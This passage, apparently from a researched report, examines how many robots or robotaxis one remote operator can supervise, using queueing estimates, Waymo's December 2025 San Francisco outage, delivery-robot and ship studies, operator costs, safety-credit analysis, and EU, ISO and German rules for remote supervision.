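The robot also needs instructions for whatever it is holding. It could choose these before it picks the object up, since an operator who presses stop halfway across the kitchen has no time to find a clear countertop. If it is holding a towel, it might just stay still. If it is carrying the pan, it should know where it can put the pan down at every point along the route, and wait at the stove if there is nowhere safe.

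## How many robots one person can look after

A robot that can reach a safe state by itself can wait there until somebody is free to help, so one person can look after several robots. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can look after at once.

### Thirty robots on paper

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate fan-out in the early 2000s. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work usefully without attention. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person must then spend on it. The formula is

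fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Suppose a robot needs 4 minutes of help in every 2 hours. Then NT is 116 minutes, IT is 4, and the fan-out is 120 ÷ 4 = 30. While the operator helps one robot, the other 29 work alone.

This is a ceiling because it assumes that the operator is never idle and that each robot needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the last one. In practice, requests overlap. If 30 robots each ask for help at random every two hours on average, and the operator spends 4 minutes on one of them, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of the other 29 will ask during that time. Interaction time also has to include the time the operator takes to get oriented. One extra minute per request would cut the fan-out from 30 to 24.

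### What waiting does to the estimate

Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these robots, and each makes 0.5 requests an hour. At 4 minutes each, those 500 requests take 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which would fully occupy 33.3 people. With only 33 on duty, the queue would keep growing.

Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, shows how many more people the company needs. Let *a* be the workload, here 33.3, and *c* the number of people on duty. If requests arrive independently and most are short while a few are long (an exponential distribution), the share of requests that have to wait is

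*C* = *X* ÷ (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. The mean wait over all requests is *C* × 4 minutes ÷ (*c* − *a*).

| People on duty | Robots per person | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 29 | 98% | 87% | 5 minutes |
| 37 | 27 | 90% | 43% | 28 seconds |
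| 40 | 25 | 83% | 19% | 7 seconds |
| 45 | 22 | 74% | 4% | 0.7 seconds |
| 49 | 20 | 68% | 0.7% | 0.1 seconds |

Forty people would probably be enough for dropped socks and blocked paths, but they would be too few for emergencies, because requests that have to wait take 36 seconds on average to reach a person. Even the average wait across all requests, 7 seconds, is longer than the whole five-second response in the earlier kitchen example, during which the robot walked 7 metres.

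The ratio of 25 robots per person also depends on the size of the pool. A lone operator with 25 such robots would take about nine minutes on average to respond, because nobody else can help when two need help at once. A start-up with 25 robots therefore can't copy the staffing ratio of a company with 1,000.

Suppose that requests suddenly triple, perhaps because of a faulty software update. The fleet then makes 1,500 requests an hour, but 40 people handling 15 each can answer only 600. After ten minutes, about 120 robots are waiting, and the newest will wait about 12 minutes. The queue eventually levels off, but only because waiting robots make no new requests. By then about 560 robots are waiting, 40 are getting help and 400 are working. Keeping up with the surge would take at least 100 people.

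The consequences of a long queue for remote help depend on what the machine does while it waits. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if no remote specialist answers, for whatever reason, Aurora's driverless trucks should remain safe and carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A long queue would therefore delay the trucks but shouldn't endanger anyone.

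### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo has the best-documented remotely assisted fleet. As of February 17, 2026, it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or one agent for about 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Some of the cars are always parked or charging, so the number of moving cars per agent is lower.

The company's cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so there were about 34 rides and 340 miles for each agent-hour. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have spent at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations alone, and these figures support that.

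Outsiders still can't calculate Waymo's fan-out, because they don't know how often the cars send requests for help or exactly how long agents take to answer each one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles send such requests, and all seven refused to answer. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo's agents are usually waiting for work or close to their limit.

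According to Waymo's letter to the senator, one agent can cover so many cars because a typical exchange lasts only seconds. The agent then returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any car. Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a car is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car also resolves most of its requests itself before an agent answers.

Waymo's agents also don't watch cars for hazards. A Tau operator has to notice a person coming too close, so a ratio of 43 would be far too high. Regulation also affects ratios. Human Progress reports that China long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, though China has since loosened the rule.

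DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October and that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of this year and notes that the expansion also needs remote staff. It is unclear how many agents Waymo has now. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. For 70 agents to cover them, the work per car would have to fall by 85 percent.

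Waymo expects a large improvement. Its letter says that requests per mile have already fallen materially and do not grow in proportion to miles. But as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The average number of requests can fall while the chance of an unexpected surge stays the same or rises.

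### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they can proceed, and wait at the junction for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, the agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

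The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during those 11 hours, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes these stops for cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the slow answers.

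Even so, the effect on emergency services was serious. At least three Waymo cars hindered them directly, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged that the city's records are incomplete, so there may have been more cases.

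Calling the company was little help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on that line. A robot company should keep some staff free for calls from people, so that a parent whose child is under a robot doesn't have to wait behind routine requests from hundreds of robots.

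The queueing calculation assumes that robots request help independently of one another. A power cut breaks that assumption because it gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If Waymo also had 70 agents on duty that evening, and each confirmation took 30 seconds, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. The 829 cars would have reached that limit if each had sent one request every six minutes, even with no requests from any other city.

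Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, Fortune (2025) reports. That seems right about the immediate cause, since the cars did what their designers intended. But the rule for when a car should ask for confirmation was also part of the software. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. Checks that add little work for agents when there are a few dozen cars can overwhelm them when there are several hundred.

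Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to send a request at each dark light, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March it couldn't say how many people it had added.

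This fix lowers the agents' workload partly by removing a human check. That is probably sensible for traffic lights, because the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Removing a check would be more worrying in a kitchen. A robot that waits for an operator's confirmation before lifting a pan of hot oil will create queues every dinner time, and a growing company will be tempted to drop the confirmation.

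More agents wouldn't have solved every problem. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if each agent handles one car without considering the others. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an agent can't advise a car that has no connection.

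Awesome Capital (2026) reports that a proposed California law would set a minimum ratio of people to vehicles. A ratio is easy to enforce, but Waymo's staffing seemed adequate until about 5 p.m. that day, so its ratio in normal conditions was a poor guide to how it would handle a surge. Response times during the worst hour of the year would be more informative. The bill would also require operators to keep records of staffing and response times, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

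### Why a stalled humanoid is different

A stopped car stays upright without power. The danger comes mostly from where it has stopped, for instance in front of an ambulance. Its passengers can usually get out.

A humanoid can keep hurting someone after it has stopped travelling, for example if it has fallen across a person's legs or closed its gripper on a child's finger. If it is standing and holding a pan of hot oil, it drains its battery while it waits for help. A 12-minute queue for help could turn a pinched finger into a serious injury, while most robotaxi passengers would only be annoyed by the same wait.

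A power cut would probably affect home robots more severely than it affected Waymo, because a neighbourhood's Wi-Fi routers would lose power together and operators could lose contact with every robot there.

### Supervising three ships

Most remote operation centres for ships still assign one operator to one vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Takeovers went materially worse when operators had 20 seconds rather than 60, and operators also did worse without software to support their decisions.

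Three vessels is far fewer than the 30 robots in the fan-out example. The ship operators had a harder job than answering short questions, because they had to understand a changing situation and take control of a vessel. Other research cited by Christensen and colleagues found that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels can last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Surveys about merchant ships suggest that takeovers take several minutes, including the walk to the controls. If two vessels need help within the same minute, one may have to operate without it.

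Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration of one person supervising several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. To give the operator more time, they propose a system in which a model interprets camera images and either chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths that stay on open water or holds the vessel in position. The operator can override the model immediately with a joystick.

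The system was tested on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run. Models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the slower models' scene understanding. A ten-second response is often acceptable on the water but would be too slow to help a falling humanoid. The tests used only one vessel, so they don't show whether the extra time would let one person supervise several.

### AURA and the delivery robot

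Many pavement delivery robots still depend on remote workers who steer or closely supervise them. A firm ratio of workers to robots is hard to find for any delivery fleet. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the operator's work by replacing steering with instructions. The operator can type "slow down", draw a path on the video or add an arrow for speed and direction, and the robot works out the detailed movements.

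In a pilot on real pavements, the robot covered 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. A person operated it 1.73 percent of the time, compared with 9.7 to 16.9 percent for three other systems. Dividing 100 by 1.73 suggests that one person could look after about 58 robots (a fan-out of 58).

But the pilot also recorded about 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, or one every 6 metres. At an ordinary walking pace, the operator would have had about four seconds between interventions, which is too short to look after another robot, let alone 57. A low share of time under human control therefore doesn't show that the robot can be left alone.

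The researchers also estimated takeovers by replaying recorded video from 29 scenarios and using software to identify when the robot's planned path needed correcting. They assumed each takeover lasted one, two or three seconds. The last column below applies the fan-out formula to their results for full human control.

| Assumed length of takeover | Time under human control | Average time between starts of takeovers | Implied fan-out |
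|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.9% | 6.6 seconds | 6.7 |
| 2 seconds | 22.4% | 8.6 seconds | 4.5 |
| 3 seconds | 28.0% | 10.2 seconds | 3.6 |

With two-second takeovers, drawing a path instead of steering cut the time under human control from 22.4 to 7.7 percent. This is good evidence that giving a robot instructions takes less of a person's time than steering it. But the assumed takeover lengths are optimistic for someone switching from another robot, since the experienced bolting operator needed 3 to 10 seconds just to gain control. If each takeover lasted ten seconds, with the gaps between takeovers given in the table, one person could look after fewer than two robots.

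The scenarios were harder than average because the researchers chose clips with obstacles, pedestrians or other complications and gave the robot inaccurate target points. An ordinary delivery would probably need less help. But the implied fan-out ranges from under 2 to 58 for essentially the same system, so a company's fan-out figure can depend more on the measure it chooses than on its robot.

### What an operator costs

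Companies have a strong reason to raise the number of robots per person. The table assumes a wage of $20 an hour and a home robot that works two hours a day. It doesn't account for taxes, equipment, training or breaks.

| Robots per operator | Wages per robot-hour | Wages per robot per month | Operators on duty, on average, for 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $1,200 | 8,333 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $120 | 833 |
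| 30 | $0.67 | $40 | 278 |

A NEO subscription costs $499 a month. If every working robot had its own remote operator, 1X would pay more than twice that per robot in wages. The subscription would cover wages only if each operator looked after at least 2.4 robots, and at 2.4 nothing would be left to pay for the robot. At 30 robots per operator, wages would take up about 8 percent of the subscription.

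1X's production targets make the problem urgent. The Next Web reports that the company aims to build 10,000 NEOs in the first year and to reach more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. It has also agreed to supply up to 10,000 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030. Covering one position around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. With one operator for each working robot, 100,000 NEOs would need about 35,000 employees, and more if most households wanted their chores done at the same time of day.

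Hiring abroad is one way to cut labor costs. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, though the longer signal delay would matter more to someone steering a robot's hands than it does to them.

Supervising only the risky steps would also help. The example in the takeover section needed nine minutes of an operator's time per hour of housework, which gives a fan-out of 6.7 and wages of $3 per robot-hour. Leaving operators enough spare time to avoid queues would raise the cost. It would still be much cheaper than constant supervision, but probably too expensive for a company that based its prices on 30 robots per person.

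The industry's main hope is that robots will learn from the help they receive and need less of it over time. The Shanghai laboratory's results make this plausible, since training on corrections cut failures on the refrigerator task to a quarter of their earlier level. If each failure still took the same amount of help, one person could look after about four times as many robots. But the laboratory's robots practised a few known chores, and home robots will keep having to work in unfamiliar kitchens.

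### Rarer requests and harder cases

Training on corrections will probably remove the easy requests first, because they provide many examples. Suppose that 90 percent of requests take 2 minutes each and the other 10 percent take 22, for an average of 4. If the robots learn to handle all the easy cases, they make 90 percent fewer requests, but the operators' work falls by only 45 percent. The fan-out then rises from 30 to about 55, whereas it would reach 300 if the work also fell by 90 percent.

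Long requests also make other robots wait longer, because an operator who is 5 minutes into a 22-minute case can't quickly switch to another robot. Waymo now has what SFCTA describes as a triage-type system for deciding which operational problems to handle first. A robot company would need something similar, and a safe way for an operator to leave a robot halfway through a task.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people with the hard parts of a job while giving them less practice. Easy requests also kept operators familiar with the controls. Without them, an operator may go months without using a particular gripper, then have to take control of it while it is holding a child's sleeve.

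A larger fan-out partly offsets the loss of practice, because each person covers more robots. Suppose a certain kind of emergency happens once in 10,000 robot-hours. An operator who covers 25 robots for 1,800 hours a year will see it four or five times a year. If the robots improve until it happens once in 100,000 robot-hours, and the operator now covers 55 of them, that falls to about once a year. Everyone is safer overall, but the operator has much less experience when the emergency does happen.

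Companies can replace some of this experience with drills. According to Waymo's letter, its agents train on recordings of real events, must pass a test for each type of request they handle and recertify every six months. A separate US team handles collisions and other complex cases, so its members get more practice with them than they would if all agents shared those cases.

Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, and its agents can leave the pool when they are tired. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks, and can take time off for fatigue. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Timing them makes sense when hundreds of cars are waiting, but if a humanoid has fallen on someone, the robot company should want the operator to take as long as necessary before moving it.

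## What laws, standards and safety arguments let a remote person count for

A company that relies on remote operators for safety has to decide how much protection to claim they provide. If its engineers expect a robot to endanger somebody once in 1,000 hours, they need to estimate how often the operator will prevent the injury. Chemical plants and refineries have faced this question for decades, because their control-room staff also watch automatic equipment and respond to alarms.

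### A tenfold reduction at most

In layer of protection analysis, process engineers estimate how often a fault will occur, such as a valve sticking open, and list the independent safeguards that could still prevent an accident. They then multiply the fault's frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed to estimate how often accidents will happen.

Engineers usually assume that an operator answering an alarm has a 0.1 probability of failure, so the response cuts the accident rate tenfold. They typically claim no greater reduction than this, and they claim it only if the alarm is clear, calls for a specific action and doesn't depend on the equipment that caused the danger. The operator must also be trained in the response and have enough time to diagnose the problem and act, often ten minutes or more.

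A remote robot operator would meet these conditions for some hazards but not others.

| Condition | Tap running into a blocked sink | Child walking towards a pan of hot oil |
|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm | Possible with a water sensor | Doubtful, because the robot's task may be going well |
| Independent of the fault | Yes, if the sensor is separate from the learned policy | Only if a separate sensor detects the child |
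| Enough time | About two minutes | A few seconds at most |
| Trained response | Turn off the tap | Depends on where the robot can put the pan |

Two minutes is less than many plants would accept, but turning off a tap is much simpler than diagnosing a refinery fault, so a tenfold credit for the tap seems defensible. The company should claim no credit in the child's case, because an operator called by an alarm would probably respond too late.

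Missed alarms reduce the credit further. One version of the failure detector SAFE caught 72 percent of failures in simulation. With that detector, even a perfect operator could reduce accidents only 3.6-fold, because 28 percent of failures would raise no alarm. If the operator also failed to answer one alarm in ten, the reduction would be 2.8-fold.

Queueing delays alone can also cause more failures than the tenfold credit allows, which is one in ten. In the earlier example of 40 operators looking after 1,000 robots, 19 percent of requests had to wait, and those requests waited 36 seconds on average. About 17 percent of all requests would wait more than five seconds, so the queue would exceed the limit if a hazard left only five seconds for somebody to pick up the request. With 45 operators, only about 3 percent of requests would wait more than five seconds.

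If the company does earn the full credit, its robot would injure somebody once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000. Reaching a target of one injury in a million hours would take a further hundredfold reduction from something else, such as a safety scanner or a lower walking speed. The company can't count the same operator twice, once for watching the video and once for answering the alarm.

Drills could test the claim. If operators responded correctly and in time in all 29 drills, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that they fail less than 10 percent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Supporting a hundredfold reduction would take 299 drills without a failure. The drills would have to resemble real hazards and come without warning, since an operator who expects a test will watch more carefully.

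### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, includes rules for a remote "supervisor" of autonomous mobile machinery. It defines supervision as remote surveillance that need not be permanent, using a device that gives the supervisor information or alerts and accepts limited commands.

The supervisor must receive enough information for a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The system must also alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that require intervention. These requirements are hard for a home robot to meet because its cameras and failure detectors have blind spots.

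The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. An operator who puts on a headset to fold laundry through a robot is therefore not acting as a supervisor, and would probably count as a "driver", the Regulation's term for someone responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a set time.

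The supervisor's commands are allowed to work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This rule makes sense for starting a robot, but read literally, it would also disable the remote stop when the camera fails, which is when an operator might most want to use it.

The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The function can remain active without somebody watching all the time, for example while the supervisor helps another robot. The section on supervision sets no response time and no limit on the number of machines per person.

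The Regulation can leave these out because it doesn't rely on the supervisor for basic protection. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a remote person is giving commands. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect nearby people, animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Like the industrial robot manual mentioned earlier, the Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

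Under another rule, which is especially difficult for humanoids to meet, a power or network failure must not create a hazardous situation, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A humanoid that went limp when it lost its connection would stop operating, as the supervision rule requires, but it would drop whatever it was holding. To comply with both rules, it would need to stop under control and keep its grip without help from the network.

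### The start date and the 2026 amendment

The Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, gives this date in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), which accounts for the latest amendment. The date is confirmed in a document on the website of the Northern Ireland Assembly, where the Regulation will also apply.

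Under a July 2026 amendment to European Union law, the European Commission will add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, and must apply by August 2, 2028. Without the amendment, a robot maker might have had to show that an AI system for detecting people met two overlapping sets of technical rules.

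That leaves a gap of up to about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Meanwhile, manufacturers will still have to meet the regulation's existing safety requirements, including those on supervision, which the amendment leaves unchanged. They can also use relevant AI Act standards to help show compliance. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the new arrangement will depend on what the Commission writes.

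### A draft standard for robots that can fall

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation state what a machine must achieve, and technical standards usually supply the tests and limits that show whether it does. Many of those tests don't exist yet for humanoids. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, September 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards. The group found that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active control.

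The study identifies stability as the main bottleneck. The average current humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, more than twice as much as NEO. If it fails badly, it may fall on and trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. The study therefore calls for an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public or untrained people. It proposes that three standards organisations divide the work, with ASTM leading on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can't certify a robot to them.

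ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, several steps from publication. Agility Robotics is helping to write it, which brings in practical experience but also gives a manufacturer influence over the rules for its own products. This is normal in standards work, and other experts have to agree to the text.

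The draft leaves out several situations in which remote operators matter most. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel only an operator controls. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that a person steered around a warehouse all day, but it could cover one that walked by itself and occasionally requested help. The draft also doesn't address hazards from handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

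### Homes have fewer specific rules

For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, its 2014 standard for personal care robots. But ISO published that standard before manufacturers were selling humanoids with remote operators to households. Complying with an ISO standard is also generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

It is unclear whether the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover every home humanoid. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so whether it is excluded depends largely on whether it counts as a household appliance. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly does, but a two-legged robot that carries laundry upstairs is harder to classify, as is a robot that a cleaning company owns and brings to customers'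 homes. The Regulation's rules on supervision would not apply to excluded robots, although other product safety law still would.

NEO's first customers and Tau's households are in the United States, where the Regulation doesn't apply. US workplace safety rules protect employees, so they don't cover a child at home. Agility Robotics reports bipartisan efforts in Congress towards regulation similar to Europe's. The company also expects robots in shops and homes to need much more advanced safety technology than robots in factories, and more evidence that it works.

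Remote stopping lacks a rule limiting the total response time, from when a hazard appears to when the robot reaches a safe state. The wireless control standard IEC 62745 covers whether a stop command gets through and what happens if it doesn't, but it doesn't ensure that an operator in another city will notice a child in danger. A useful rule for home robots would require manufacturers to state which hazards they expect a remote person to handle, how quickly, and what the robot does if nobody answers.

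### Remote control only where the vehicle can stop itself

Driverless cars raise a related problem. Suppose a remote operator is driving a car through a construction site that its software can't handle, and the connection fails halfway. The car must then rely on that software. Remote control, which companies often present as a way to extend where their cars can go, may therefore take a car somewhere it has no dependable way to stop safely.

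In May 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposed giving remote control its own operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. This domain would be limited to conditions in which the vehicle can still reach a minimal-risk condition without the connection. A dedicated system on the vehicle would handle this manoeuvre, and it would have to take account of the surroundings because braking in a straight line can cause a crash.

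The car could then enter the construction site under remote control only if it could safely stop there by itself. The restriction would apply whether the operator steers or only gives advice. A company could still avoid areas with poor reception, but a lost connection would only interrupt the trip, because the car could still stop safely. The paper supports this limit on where such cars may go even though one of its four authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company.

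The dedicated system would have to handle the same confusing scene that the main software couldn't. Finding a safe place to stop is easier than driving all the way through, but it may still be hard among workers and temporary barriers. The proposal gives an example but doesn't show that anyone can build a reliable system of this kind. It also acknowledges that a minimal-risk condition may not be a safe state, because the least dangerous option available can still be too dangerous. The paper leaves open whether operators should be allowed to exceed the limit in extreme cases, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster.

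The same rule would work well for humanoids. An operator might be able to steer a robot up a staircase that its policy can't climb, but if the link failed partway up, the robot would have to balance or sit down by itself. Under the proposal, the robot would be allowed to start climbing only if it could do that. The company could then rely on the operator only to complete the task, such as carrying laundry upstairs, and would not need to claim safety credit for the operator preventing falls.

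### Germany's rules for remote operators

German law treats self-driving cars separately from cars that a person drives remotely, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* explains.

| German rules | What the vehicle must do | Remote person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Recognise its limits and put itself into a minimal-risk state when it reaches them or has a relevant malfunction | Assess the situation after the manoeuvre |
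| Remotely driven cars | Have a function for a minimal-risk manoeuvre | Drive within an approved area, with conditions on network coverage, weather, time and traffic |

This order makes sense for self-driving cars because the car first makes itself as safe as it can, which gives the person time to look around and decide what to do next. Koopman argued for something similar after the Cruise crash, in which the car moved again before anyone had assessed the scene.

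The rules for remotely driven cars are less complete. They require the function without specifying in detail how it must work, so the quality of the approval process matters a great deal. British guidance, BSI Flex 1886, goes further and calls for the car to have enough self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when the link fails. It also warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

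Germany's rules and the Machinery Regulation both leave the most urgent action to the machine. Afterwards, a remote driver in Germany can steer a car through traffic, while a supervisor under the Regulation can only start the machine, stop it or move it to safety. The German rules would therefore be a closer model for the work of a home robot company that wants its staff to do chores remotely, although the Regulation would be a better model for protection.

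### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety chief

Companies usually decide internally how much to rely on people or machines, and outsiders rarely see the arguments. A lawsuit against Figure may eventually make some of them public. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it on November 21, 2025, in a federal court in Northern California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he alleges Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also alleges that it dismissed several of his concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

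Gruendel says he warned that the robots could fracture a human skull. According to The Rundown Robotics, he also described a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that executives, including chief executive Brett Adcock, pushed to weaken safety measures. He also says the company asked him to prepare a safety roadmap for investors.

Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). No trial had tested the claims by early December 2026, so they can't show that Figure's robots are unusually dangerous or that its safety programme was poor.

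If the refrigerator account is accurate, though, this kind of failure happens too fast for a remote stop to prevent, so protection would have to come from limits on the arm's force and speed. The people who propose such limits need enough authority inside the company to delay a product, because a court case years later is a poor substitute for that authority.

### A safeguard, or someone to blame

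The case for keeping a person involved is strongest while learned policies remain unproven, because a person may recognise a danger that nobody anticipated. Operators are imperfect, but without one the household would rely entirely on software that, in Figure's own tests, failed 44 percent of tasks in unfamiliar homes.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including ISO, NASA and US aviation standards, and groups them into six categories. One category covers requirements that people keep ultimate authority and can override the robot. Another covers safety measures, such as a robot entering a safe mode when it fails. This is good evidence that experts want both human authority and automatic protection, but it doesn't measure how often an override prevents an injury.

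Critics worry that the person may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company that designed the system. The operator in the Tempe crash later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She was partly responsible, but so was Uber, whose decisions about staffing and automatic braking made the car depend on her attention.

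Both views can be right, since Tau's operators may prevent injuries on most visits and still have no chance of stopping an arm that moves too fast. Whether it is fair to blame an operator should depend on what they could see, how long they had to react and whether the company allowed them to stop the robot without penalty. A company could record all three for each incident, along with how many other robots the operator was supervising.

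Responsibility should also match the risk reduction that the manufacturer claimed for its remote operators in advance. If its safety analysis assumes that operators will fail to prevent one accident in ten, some failures are expected, and it would be unreasonable to treat each one as misconduct. The manufacturer chose to rely on a safeguard with that failure rate, so it should have to explain why nothing else prevented the accident when an operator failed.
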